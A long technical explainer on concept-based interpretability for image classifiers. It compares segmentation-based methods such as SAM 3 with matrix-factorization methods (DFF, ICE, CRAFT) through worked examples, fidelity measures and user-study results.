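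The main score combines two abilities. One is finding and outlining the right objects in photographs that contain the concept, scored from 0 to 100. The other is judging whether the concept is present at all, scored from −1 to 1. The overall score is the product of the two. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier system in the test and 72.8 for people. Its results varied by type of phrase, as these five of the test's seven parts show:

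| Part of the test | People, overall | SAM 3, overall | SAM 3, outlining | SAM 3, presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded pictures | 70.4 | 60.3 | 67.0 | 0.90 |
| Sports equipment | 80.4 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 0.89 |
| Food and drink | 78.3 | 56.1 | 69.2 | 0.81 |
| Attributes | 80.2 | 54.2 | 71.0 | 0.76 |
| Common Wikidata entries | 71.6 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 0.70 |

On attributes, SAM 3 outlined objects as well as it did on any other part of the test, but it was much worse at judging whether the concept was present. When the researchers had a separate model judge presence from the photograph and the phrase, the overall score for attributes rose from 54.2 to 71.1, while the score for crowded pictures rose only from 60.3 to 61.3. Most of the trouble with attributes was therefore in recognising them, which more accurate outlines alone would not have fixed.

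SAM 3 similarly separates recognising a concept from outlining an object. Carion and colleagues observe that recognition can require cues from the entire image, while outlining is a local task, and that making the same components do both can be counterproductive. They added a "presence token", which gives a single probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. SAM 3 multiplies this probability by each candidate object's score, so a probability of 0.9 and a candidate score of 0.8 give a final score of 0.72. In a comparison of smaller training runs, adding the token raised the presence score from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the outlining score from 65.4 to 63.4, for a small overall gain.

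A presence score seems better suited to fog than a mask, because it is a single score for the whole image. But SAM 3's results don't show that this would work. Its training data pairs phrases with masks, and annotators could reject phrases that were ambiguous or that they couldn't match to a region. Phrases like "brand identity" are therefore likely to be rare in both the training and test data.

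Carion and colleagues report further weaknesses with specialised concepts, such as types of aircraft and medical terms, and with unusual images, such as thermal photographs. Training on a few labelled examples helps. For more complicated requests, they connected SAM 3 to a language model that can also process images. The language model proposes simple phrases, checks the masks that SAM 3 returns, and repeats the process until it accepts the result. On ReasonSeg, a test of requests that require reasoning, the best combination scored 74.0, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier method.

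### Abstract concepts that still have a mask

Two papers from 2026 test requests that go well beyond naming an object. Sahoo and Gkioxari (2026), in *Conversational Image Segmentation*, give a model a photograph and a request such as "surfaces suitable for hot cookware", and ask it to mark the right pixels. Their benchmark has 1,687 examples, divided almost evenly among five types of concept:

| Type | Example |
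|---|---|
| Entities | "weathered wooden furniture" |
| Space and layout | "items blocking the walkway" |
| Relations and events | "the player about to catch the ball" |
| Uses and functions | "surfaces suitable for hot cookware" |
| Physics and safety | "objects likely to tip over" |

These concepts are abstract because appearance alone doesn't determine whether they apply. A chair blocks a walkway because of where it stands, and a photograph of the same chair against a wall could produce the same patch. Sahoo and Gkioxari found existing segmentation models inadequate for such requests. Their model combines a later version of SAM with a language model that receives both the words and the image, so it can consider the surroundings. They trained it on 106,000 automatically generated examples of this kind, as well as simpler ones, and report significant gains on the benchmark.

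But the way the benchmark was built excludes scene-level concepts almost by definition. For each photograph, a model describes five to seven regions, and other programs find masks for them. The model then writes requests that apply to some of these regions, and a further check removes requests that don't match their masks. This process can produce "objects likely to tip over", but not "a deserted street" as a description of the whole picture, because it has no region for the whole picture. Success on the benchmark would therefore show only that a model can locate abstract concepts that apply to particular regions.

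*ConceptSeg-R1* (Zhao, Pang et al., 2026) sorts concepts by how much context they require. Context-independent concepts, such as most kinds of animal and object, depend mainly on their own appearance. Context-dependent concepts include shadows, camouflaged animals, defects in manufactured parts and medical lesions, which stand out or blend in relative to something else. Context-reasoning concepts require comparing images, following events over time, or knowing what something is for. The paper argues that models such as SAM 3 mainly handle context-independent concepts.

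Their method receives reference images, a target image and a written request. It works out a rule from some of the references, checks the rule by locating the concept in the others, and then applies it to the target. It passes the result to SAM 3, which draws the mask. During training, part of the reward is the product of two overlaps with the correct boxes, one for the reference check and one for the target. If the rule fails completely on the check, this part is zero even when the model guesses the target correctly, which discourages it from memorising answers.

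Zhao and colleagues evaluated the method on 16 benchmarks covering all three kinds of concept and report strong performance throughout. For context-dependent concepts, however, an accurate mask can still produce an uninformative patch. A model that sees the whole photograph can outline a shadow precisely, but if a program then cuts out the shadow and passes it through a classifier alone, the patch shows only dark pavement. To benefit from the better mask, a discovery method would have to keep the photograph intact and use the mask only to select which position vectors to examine.

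### Does the classifier use what the segmenter finds?

Even a segmenter that could find every concept on request would not show which concepts a classifier uses. SAM 3 is a separate network, and its image and text encoders learned from 5.4 billion image-text pairs. It can find shadows, but a classifier trained on ImageNet may ignore them or not represent them at all.

Someone also has to tell SAM 3 what to look for. It could find the arms in photographs of dumbbells, but only if an analyst suspected that arms mattered. A program could instead try thousands of phrases from a prepared list, but it would find only concepts on that list.

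An analyst who suspects that the classifier relies on arms to recognize dumbbells could still use SAM 3 to find the arms, hide them, and measure how much the dumbbell score falls. The analyst should also hide regions of similar size elsewhere in the photographs, since hiding anything can change the score. EAC does much the same with its regions, except that here the analyst chooses the concept in advance.

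Hiding doesn't work for fog, because hiding every foggy pixel hides the street as well. The analyst would need pictures of the same street with and without fog. Without those, a model that classifies whole images rather than segments could automatically label a large collection of photographs as foggy or clear, and these could be used to train a CAV. But if most of the foggy photographs came from the countryside, the CAV could encode fields and hedges along with the fog.

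## How does matrix factorization find concepts without segments?

A discovery method can pass a whole photograph through the network and search for concepts among the resulting position vectors, without cutting out segments. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) used this approach a year before ACE appeared. Its method, Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), describes each position vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns. A later method, Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), connects such patterns to the class score.

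### Stacking the position vectors

DFF starts with n photographs and a layer whose feature maps have h × w positions and c channels. It stacks the position vectors from all the photographs as rows of a single matrix, V, which has n × h × w rows and c columns. For 50 photographs and the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, V has 50 × 7 × 7 = 2,450 rows of 2,048 numbers. Shuffling the rows wouldn't change the concepts, because DFF doesn't use the arrangement of the positions to find them.

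DFF then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to V:

V ≈ SP, with no negative entries in S or P

P has one row for each of k concepts, and each row is a direction in activation space, like a CAV. S has one row for each position and one column for each concept, and each entry is the strength of that concept at that position. The user chooses k. With k = 10, S and P together contain about 45,000 numbers, while V contains about five million, so S and P can't reproduce V exactly. The directions therefore have to help describe many positions.

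To show where a concept is active, DFF reshapes that concept's column of S into one grid per photograph and enlarges each grid to the photograph's size. The active positions don't have to touch, so one concept can cover every print on a muddy kitchen floor.

This is non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. It suits many convolutional networks because their layers replace negative values with zero, so V has no negative entries. Each position vector is then a sum of concepts, and no concept can cancel out part of another. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) illustrates this with 2,429 small photographs of faces. The factors look like eyes, noses, moustaches and lips, because they can only be added together to build a face.

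Another of his examples is closer to a feature map. In an aerial image that records over a hundred wavelengths, a pixel that covers 30% grass and 70% road reflects roughly 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times the spectrum of road. NMF can recover the two spectra and their proportions in each pixel. A position vector may similarly combine several things within its receptive field, but a network doesn't simply add them, so the sum is only an approximation.

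### Four positions on a kitchen floor

Suppose a strip of kitchen floor covers four positions in a row, in a layer with only two channels. The direction for "mud" is (3, 1) and the direction for "tile" is (1, 2):

| Position | Contents | Mud score | Tile score | Position vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thick print | 2 | 0 | (6, 2) |
| 2 | Faint tile | 0 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | Clear tile | 0 | 2 | (2, 4) |
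| 4 | Part of a print on tile | 1 | 1 | (4, 3) |

The network supplies only V, the last column. The two columns of scores form S, and the two directions form P. At position 4, for example, 1 × (3, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (4, 3). The map for mud is 2, 0, 0, 1, so one concept covers both ends of the strip but not the clean tile between them. Position 4 has a nonzero score in both maps.

To find S and P, a program usually starts with guesses and improves the two matrices in turn. One common rule for S is

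S ← S ∘ (VPᵀ) / (SPPᵀ)

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, and the program multiplies (∘) and divides entry by entry. Suppose it already has the right directions and has guessed 0.5 for both scores at position 4. For mud, the top of the fraction is 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15. The guess rebuilds the position vector as (2, 1.5), so the bottom is 2 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 7.5. For tile, the two numbers are 10 and 5. Both ratios are 2, so both scores double to the correct value of 1.

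The factorization usually takes many rounds of updates, with a matching rule for P. The rules never produce a negative entry or increase the squared error, but they can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so different starting guesses can lead to different concepts. Gillis notes that finding the best factorization is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

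### More than one exact answer

Even a perfect fit may not determine the concepts. In the kitchen example, a program could use (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its directions and copy V into S. The product would again equal V, but the concepts would be the two raw channels, and both would be active at all four positions. This solution isn't possible for ResNet-50 when k is 10, because it would need 2,048 concepts. Other ambiguities can remain, and Gillis points out that they lead to different interpretations of the same data. A common remedy is to favour solutions with many zeros in S, which here would favour mud and tile over the raw channels.

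*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) shows that an algorithm can efficiently find a factorization if it is separable, meaning that each concept is the only one present in at least one row. The kitchen factorization is separable because mud is alone at position 1 and tile is alone at positions 2 and 3. Using the raw channels as concepts would not be separable, because neither channel is ever active alone. Mud and tile are the only separable solution with two concepts, apart from reordering them or rescaling them, for example by doubling a direction and halving its scores.

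Real feature maps may not meet this condition. If no position showed mud without tile, the direction for mud could include some tile, and the fit would not reveal it. For this reason, *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu and Huang, 2018) closely ties the interpretability of NMF to the uniqueness of its factors.

The problem affects sparse autoencoders as well as NMF. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, observe that the same sparse autoencoder can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random starting point changes. If two runs each return a concept that looks like mud, removing it may change the network's activations differently in each run. Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask which assumptions about those causes make the answer unique,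 apart from relabelling. Their results concern complete probability distributions, so they don't establish how many photographs a method needs in practice.

### K-means as a stricter factorization

K-means solves the same problem under a tighter restriction, as Bauckhage (2015) proves in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization*. Each row of S must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by P selects one row of P, the centre of that position's cluster. The squared difference between V and SP is then the sum of squared distances from each row of V to its cluster centre, the quantity k-means minimizes.

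The proof also shows why the centres are averages. For a given assignment of points to clusters, the best P is

P = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀV

SᵀV sums the vectors in each cluster, and SᵀS is a diagonal matrix of the cluster sizes, so the formula divides each cluster's sum by its size.

With two clusters, the best division of the kitchen floor puts positions 1 and 4 together, with a centre of (5, 2.5), and positions 2 and 3 together, with a centre of (1.5, 3). The total squared error is 5, compared with zero for NMF. More important is what k-means loses:

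- Position 4 counts only as mud, and the tile there disappears.
- Positions 1 and 4 both get a mud score of 1, although one has twice as much mud as the other.
- The centre of the mud cluster equals 1.5 times the mud direction plus 0.5 times the tile direction, so the concept itself is partly tile.

A third cluster would halve the error, but it might represent "print on tile" as a separate concept or split tile into strong and faint. K-means needs extra clusters for combinations and strengths that NMF can express with the same two directions. *A Unified Matrix Factorization Framework for Classical and Robust Clustering* (2025) starts from the same formula and loosens the restriction, so a point can belong partly to several clusters.

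*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) extends this view to other discovery methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers but requires the directions to be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder uses a neural network to compute S and limits how many concepts can be active at once.

PCA always achieves the smallest squared error for a given number of directions, but its directions can be hard to interpret. On the kitchen floor, if we don't subtract the average first, the directions are about (0.82, 0.58) and (0.58, −0.82). The first is a blend of mud and tile. The second is roughly mud minus tile, with scores of 1.8, −1.1, −2.1 and −0.1 at the four positions. Position 4 contains both materials, but its score is close to zero because the two cancel out.

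Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes, using one vector per image from ResNet-50's penultimate layer:

| | K-means | NMF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding the activations | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Share of concept scores equal to zero | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Change in the concepts between samples of images | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

(The paper describes the middle measure as the share of scores that are not zero, but k-means could reach 0.95 only if it is the share that are zero.) NMF's error is close to PCA's, and its concepts are much steadier. K-means gives a coarser description, but its concepts are steadier still.

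### What Deep Feature Factorization found

Collins and colleagues tested DFF on small sets of photographs of the same subject, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. In photographs of a gymnast, a single concept covered most of her body. With k = 2, DFF separated her midsection from her limbs, with k = 3 it also separated her arms from her legs, and with k = 4 it added a concept for the beam. The leg concept covered her legs in different poses.

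DFF differs most clearly from ACE in how it handles limbs. Two arms and two legs can lie in four different parts of a photograph, and DFF put them all in one map. ACE could also have grouped them, but only as separate patches.

DFF worked with as few as five photographs, and on subjects outside the network's classes, such as pyramids and the Taj Mahal. In photographs of motorbikes, it found a concept for the riders at k = 4, although people appeared in only 60% of the pictures. At k = 3, it divided wheels into a top half and a bottom half. Someone looking for a "wheel" concept would consider that a mistake, but the two halves may produce different activations in the network.

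The maps are coarse because late layers have few positions. Collins and colleagues compared them with hand-drawn outlines by dividing the overlap between the two areas by their combined area. With four concepts on photographs of elephants, the score was 58% for the torso, back and head together but only 16% for the legs. The score for the legs is low partly because of the scoring method. To turn a map into a region, they kept the highest quarter of its values across the set of photographs, so a part that covers 5% of the picture can score at most 5/25 = 20%, even if the map is centred on it perfectly.

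For cows, DFF scored 41% on heads, 59% on necks and torsos, and 22% on legs. A method that had learned from hand-labelled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. DFF fell further behind on horses' heads, with 29% against 47%. Collins and colleagues still had to match DFF's concepts to the names of the parts, but they looked at only five of about 140 photographs to do so.

They also used DFF to locate the object that a set of photographs had in common. With one concept and a step that sharpened its maps, DFF produced an acceptable box 43.5% of the time on average, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. The results ranged from 8% for chairs to 75% for cats. They drew each box from only the largest connected region in a map, so the test did not measure DFF's ability to represent scattered evidence.

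None of these tests involved the classifier's output. DFF finds parts of images that a layer represents similarly, and a beam can appear in every photograph of a gymnast without affecting any class score.

### From concept maps to a class score

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which applies NMF to photographs of one class. The method is "invertible" because multiplying S by P converts the concept scores back into approximate activations, which the rest of the network can process. ACE cannot reconstruct activations this way because it discards most of its segments and keeps only cluster membership for the others.

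ICE works best on the last feature map of a network such as ResNet-50, where only two simple operations remain. Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions, and a final layer multiplies the averages by the class's weights, w, and adds a constant, b. If v̄ is the average of a photograph's position vectors, then

class score = w · v̄ + b

NMF doesn't rebuild V exactly, so Zhang and colleagues include a residual matrix U that holds whatever the concepts leave out:

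V = SP + U

Averaging both sides over the positions of one photograph gives

v̄ = s̄₁p₁ + s̄₂p₂ + … + s̄ₖpₖ + ū

where pⱼ is the direction of concept j, s̄ⱼ is its average score in that photograph, and ū is the average residual. Substituting this into the class score gives

class score = s̄₁(w · p₁) + … + s̄ₖ(w · pₖ) + w · ū + b

Each concept therefore contributes its average strength in the photograph times the fixed weight w · pⱼ. The equation is exact if it includes the residual. HU-MCD later split the class score in much the same way.

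Suppose the kitchen floor belongs to a class called "dirty floor", with w = (2, −1) and b = 1. The average position vector is (3.25, 2.75), so the class score is 6.5 − 2.75 + 1 = 4.75. ICE would divide it like this:

| | Average score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0.75 | 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 | 3.75 |
| Tile | 1 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Residual | | | 0 |
| Constant | | | 1 |

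Tile is present at three of the four positions but contributes nothing. Fel and colleagues point out that the same may be true of grass in photographs of St Bernards.

With only one concept, the best direction is (0.82, 0.58), the same blend that PCA found first. It would contribute about 4.48, and the residual would contribute −0.73. An explanation that omitted the residual would total 5.48 instead of 4.75.

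The weight w · pⱼ is also how fast the class score rises with the average strength of concept j, and it is the same for every photograph. A TCAV score would therefore be uninformative at this layer, because it would be 1 for any concept with a positive weight and 0 for any other. ICE uses the size of the weight instead. At earlier layers the sensitivity varies between photographs, so ICE estimates the average sensitivity, and the contributions no longer add up exactly.

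To explain a new photograph, ICE keeps P fixed and solves only for S. It illustrates each concept with the photographs that have the highest average score for that concept, and highlights the positions where the concept's map is above half of its range. The highlighted area can be in several pieces.

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, kept ICE's concepts but replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree, which predicts a class through a series of if-then rules. They argue that numerical weights are sometimes hard to interpret and that a tree can show how concepts interact. In their own evaluation, the trees were easier to interpret than ICE's explanations.

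### Two measures of fidelity

Because ICE can convert concepts back into predictions, Zhang and colleagues could measure how much the explanation leaves out. Write F(x) for the original network's output on image x, and F̂(x) for its output when it processes SP instead of V. They define two measures:

Fid_c = (number of images for which F and F̂ predict the same class) / (number of images)

Fid_r = Σ|F(x) − F̂(x)| / (Σ|F(x)| + ε)

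Fid_c measures agreement on the class, so higher is better. Fid_r measures the relative error in the class score, so lower is better. The small number ε prevents division by zero. In the one-concept version of the kitchen example, Fid_r is 0.73/4.75, or about 15%, but Fid_c could still be perfect if "dirty floor" remained the highest-scoring class.

The researchers tested NMF, PCA and k-means on two versions of ResNet-50, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for 200 bird species. They fitted each method separately to every class, with 5 to 50 concepts in steps of five. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures, and k-means had the worst. NMF was close behind PCA, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. All three methods improved with more concepts. With at least 30 concepts, using the NMF or PCA approximation of the network as the classifier reduced accuracy by only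 2 to 5%.

For Fid_c, the researchers considered only five candidate classes per image, which makes agreement easier than it would be with all 1,000. Both measures also depend on averages over positions, so errors in different parts of a photograph can cancel out, and good fidelity doesn't guarantee that a concept's map is right. On the kitchen floor, k-means overestimates some activations and underestimates others by the same total amount, so its rebuilt class score is exactly 4.75 even though it omits the tile at position 4.

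A close match to the activations doesn't guarantee good fidelity either. NMF treats an error in any channel alike, but an error in a channel with a large class weight changes the score more. *FACE* addresses this by adding a second term to the quantity that NMF minimizes:

λ · KL(original class probabilities ‖ rebuilt class probabilities)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets its weight relative to the error in the activations. If the divergence for an image is at most ε, the differences between its class probabilities add up to at most √(2ε). For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the total difference to 0.2. This bound limits how much the predictions can differ, but it doesn't ensure that people can recognise the concepts.

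### Do people find the concepts clearer?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the concepts apart. Each of the 157 participants saw concepts from only one method and one of three settings: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Inception-V3 on ImageNet, or ResNet-50 on birds. After five practice images, they answered 15 questions by matching a highlighted concept to one of five from the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The HU-MCD study later used the same kind of question. Zhang and colleagues used only photographs in which the highlighted concept was strongly active.

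| Setting | NMF | K-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF had the highest average in every setting, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are "at least equally interpretable" to those from clustering. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, and with about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. PCA had the best fidelity, but people found its concepts the hardest to match, and NMF beat it in all three settings with p-values below 0.001.

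Participants' confidence poorly reflected their accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, those who saw PCA's concepts reported 78% confidence but got 38% of the answers right. Those who saw NMF's concepts were equally confident and got nearly twice as many right. Participants also described each concept in one or two words. On birds, these descriptions agreed more for NMF and k-means than for PCA, but the differences on ImageNet were not significant.

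The study doesn't show whether NMF's concepts are clearer than ACE's. Its "clustering" method applied k-means to the position vectors in V, not to segments passed through the network separately. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the two would produce similar concepts and used the position version to represent ACE. But all three methods in the study started from whole photographs, and none used SLIC, resizing or grey fill. Like the fidelity results, the comparison is between ways of factorizing the same matrix, so it can't show the effect of segmentation. The HU-MCD study tested ACE's segments but didn't include NMF.

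## Why do some factorization methods still use crops?

ICE and Deep Feature Factorization take their vectors from whole photographs. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) also uses NMF, but it first cuts rectangular crops out of the photographs and passes each one through the network separately. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. CRAFT's explanation points to dirt and to the ski trousers people wear to clear snow, two concepts it found in pictures the network classifies as shovels. An ordinary heatmap of the same photograph shows which pixels matter, but not that the network may have treated a spacesuit as ski trousers.

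### From crops to concepts

CRAFT finds the concepts for a class in five steps:

1. It collects photographs that the network assigns to the class, whether or not their labels agree.
2. It cuts random crops from them and enlarges each crop to the network's input size.
3. It passes each crop through the network and averages every channel over all positions, which gives one vector per crop.
4. It stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix V and uses NMF to find V ≈ SP. Each row of S now holds the concept scores of a crop, not of a position.
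5. It illustrates each concept with the crops that score highest on it.

Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in their experiments. They selected photographs based on the network's predictions because a set of correctly classified images could hide the network's biases and mistakes.

CRAFT uses crops instead of segments partly because a rectangle fills the frame without grey padding. It also argues that modern networks train on crops, so crops are familiar input. It cites RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, but only CutMix cuts rectangles out of photographs, and it pastes them into other photographs. Ordinary random cropping supports the argument better. A common recipe for training on ImageNet picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and enlarges it. The CRAFT software published by DEEL, the research project behind the method, uses crops 64 pixels wide by default.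 In a photograph 224 pixels square, such a crop covers 8.2% of the area, just inside that range. ACE's segments average between 1.25% and 6.7%, which is below it.

Square crops also keep their proportions when resized, but enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 224 pixels magnifies it 3.5 times, which changes fine textures.

### A crop is still one connected patch

A crop can contain things that segmentation would separate. If two muddy prints are close together, one crop can include both and the clean tile between them. But the crop is a single connected rectangle, and the network receives nothing from outside it.

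Suppose two small objects are side by side in a 224-pixel photograph, away from its edges, and CRAFT places 64-pixel crops at random. If the objects are 20 pixels apart, about 11% of the crops include both. At 50 pixels the share is about 3.5%, and at 64 pixels or more it is zero. Larger crops could include objects that are farther apart, but they would also mix more things together.

A method can therefore drop segmentation without dropping the requirement that its evidence lie in one connected patch:

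| Method | What it passes through the network | What sets the boundaries | Are the surroundings included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments | Colour and position | No |
| HU-MCD | Regions | SAM's masks | Only a narrow band |
| CRAFT | Crops | Chance | Only inside the rectangle |
| ICE | Whole photographs | No cutting | Yes |

Crops have the advantage of showing the analyst everything that affected the vector. When a method uses the whole photograph, a position vector in a late layer can depend on much of the image, so the area that ICE highlights may not include everything that produced the score. But a grey crop, like a grey segment, could be fog, sky or a painted wall.

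### Applying the concepts to a whole photograph

Like ICE, CRAFT keeps the directions in P fixed when it explains a new photograph. It passes the whole photograph through the network to get a vector v, and looks for the non-negative scores s that minimize

½‖v − sP‖²

CRAFT is restricted to one rectangular crop at a time only while it learns its directions. Afterwards, if v is again an average over all positions, two muddy prints in opposite corners both raise the score for mud. CRAFT can therefore represent scattered evidence if single crops show typical pieces of it. But it can't learn a direction for something that no crop shows, such as the contrast between a crisp lamp post and a faded one at the far end of a street.

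The directions may also fit a whole photograph less well than the crops. A bicycle spoke 2 pixels wide in the photograph was 7 pixels wide in the enlarged crop, and the network may represent the two widths differently. Averaging over the whole photograph also lowers the scores. If mud fills a crop and gets a score of 1, the same mud would get only about 0.08 in the whole photograph, even if its activations didn't change.

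CRAFT's scores are averages, so they don't show where a concept is. ICE has a score for every position and can draw a map directly. CRAFT instead calculates how much a concept's score would change if the pixels changed. This is awkward because the score comes from a minimization, not a formula one can differentiate.

Fel and colleagues solve this with implicit differentiation, which uses a condition that holds at the minimum. If P includes only the concepts with scores above zero, the condition is

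(sP − v)Pᵀ = 0

When v changes by a small amount dv, the scores must change by an amount ds that keeps the condition true:

ds = dv · Pᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹

A concept whose score the non-negativity rule holds at zero normally stays there, so its derivative is zero.

On the kitchen floor, where the directions for mud and tile were (3, 1) and (1, 2), this makes the mud score equal to 0.4 times the first channel minus 0.2 times the second. The average vector was (3.25, 2.75), so the score is 0.75, as before. Raising the first channel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.04. The program then works back through the network's layers to find which pixels affect those channels. Any gradient-based heatmap method can use the result to map a single concept, and the map can highlight several separate areas.

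### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. Fel and colleagues object that gradients in large networks are noisy, and that the noise grows in layers further from the output. Their alternative is to multiply each concept's score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and record how much the class score Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

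Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | the multipliers of all other concepts)] / Var(Y)

The top of the fraction is the average variance that remains when only concept i varies.

If the concepts' contributions add up, as they do in ICE's last layer, Tᵢ is the square of concept i's contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Suppose bodywork adds 4 to a police van's score, wheels add 2 and road subtracts 2. The indices are 16/24, 4/24 and 4/24, or about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Wheels and road get the same index although wheels raise the score and road lowers it. TCAV scores at this layer would be 1, 1 and 0, which show the direction of each effect but not its size.

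Sobol indices can also show that two concepts matter jointly. If the class score were 6 times the product of two multipliers, neither concept would have any effect without the other, and each would have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices add up to more than 1 because both include the joint effect. But the indices don't show whether the concepts have to be in a particular arrangement.

The researchers compared the rankings by removing and adding concepts on 100,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the test five times. Following the Sobol ranking changed the class score faster than following the TCAV ranking, for NMF and for three other factorizations. Some advantage was to be expected, because they removed concepts by setting their scores to zero, much as the Sobol calculation does. The test took place entirely in activation space, so it doesn't show whether the maps highlight the right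 pixels.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Layers closer to a network's output increasingly merge the features of a class, so a concept from a late layer may combine several things. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops that score highest on it, passing them through the network to an earlier layer, and factorizing the activations there. The "recursive" in CRAFT's name refers to this step.

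Fel and colleagues tested the results on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. Participants saw five crops from one class and picked the one that belonged to a different concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The machine learning group was right 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the split ones, but the difference was not significant. The other group was right 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the split ones (p = 0.043).

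When participants had to choose whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the split one, about 75% of their answers favoured the split group. This test is less demanding because a smaller, more uniform group will often look like the better match for one of its own members.

Using an earlier layer can split "wheel and mudguard" into two concepts, but it can't combine pieces of evidence that no single crop contained together. This is because the crops are the same and earlier layers have smaller receptive fields.

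### Is grass at the top of a photograph a different concept?

Another reason not to use ICE, according to Fel and colleagues, is that it finds "localized concepts", so grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top.

The factorization can't cause this, because it doesn't use information about where each row of its matrix came from. If grass produces the same vector at the top and bottom of an image, the two rows are identical and can have identical scores. Zhang and colleagues note that a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so each vector describes its own part of the image and is computed in the same way.

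Any split must therefore come from differences between the vectors, which could arise in several ways:

- Grass near the bottom is usually closer to the camera, so its blades are larger and sharper.
- The surroundings differ. A late position vector may draw on a dog's paws in one place and on trees in the other.
- Most convolutional networks add a border of zeros around their feature maps, and position vectors near an edge can be affected by it.

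Cropping would remove the paws and the trees if they fall outside the rectangle. Each crop also has its own border of zeros, wherever in the image it came from, and averaging over positions removes the location within the crop. But cropping doesn't remove the effect of distance from the camera, so if near and distant grass look different enough, CRAFT could split them too.

Fel and colleagues give no experiment to support their grass example. Results from Deep Feature Factorization, which also uses position vectors, are mixed. It found a single concept for a gymnast's arms and legs, which would be unlikely if location alone separated concepts. It also found separate concepts for the top and bottom halves of wheels, which might be due to their location or to differences in their appearance and surroundings.

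One could test this directly by pasting the same square of grass near the top and near the bottom of otherwise identical photographs and comparing ICE's scores. The objection applies more to the original CAVs, because they can encode a concept's position.

### Do the explanations help people predict the classifier?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations, repeating this process for a total of three rounds. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations didn't improve accuracy, and a lower score means people did worse with explanations than without them.

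There were three tasks: huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias to discover; fossil and modern leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify; and kit foxes and red foxes, where the classifier made puzzling mistakes. One version of CRAFT showed only the concepts for the whole class, like ACE, and the full version added maps for each image:

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
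|---|---|---|---|
| Control condition | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, class concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people without explanations were right 62% of the time, and people with full CRAFT explanations were right 94% of the time. The maps account for part of this gain. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap was small, and ACE's score was close to the control's. On foxes, no method helped, and people with ACE's explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those without any.

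Each version of CRAFT and ACE had 22 to 32 participants per task. (The three group sizes for huskies and wolves add up to 76, although the paper reports 84 participants.) CRAFT's class concepts beat ACE's on every task. But the two methods differ in their patches, factorization and importance scores, so the benchmark can't show how much of the lead came from using crops.

It also has little bearing on non-contiguous concepts. The well-known bias in the husky and wolf photographs is that the wolves are standing in snow, which is still visible in a small crop.

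### Choosing crops by what activates the network

Random crops can cut a wheel in half or contain only background. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, make this criticism and propose a method, ABC, that places the crops where the network is active. (They also describe ICE as cutting images with SLIC, which it doesn't do.)

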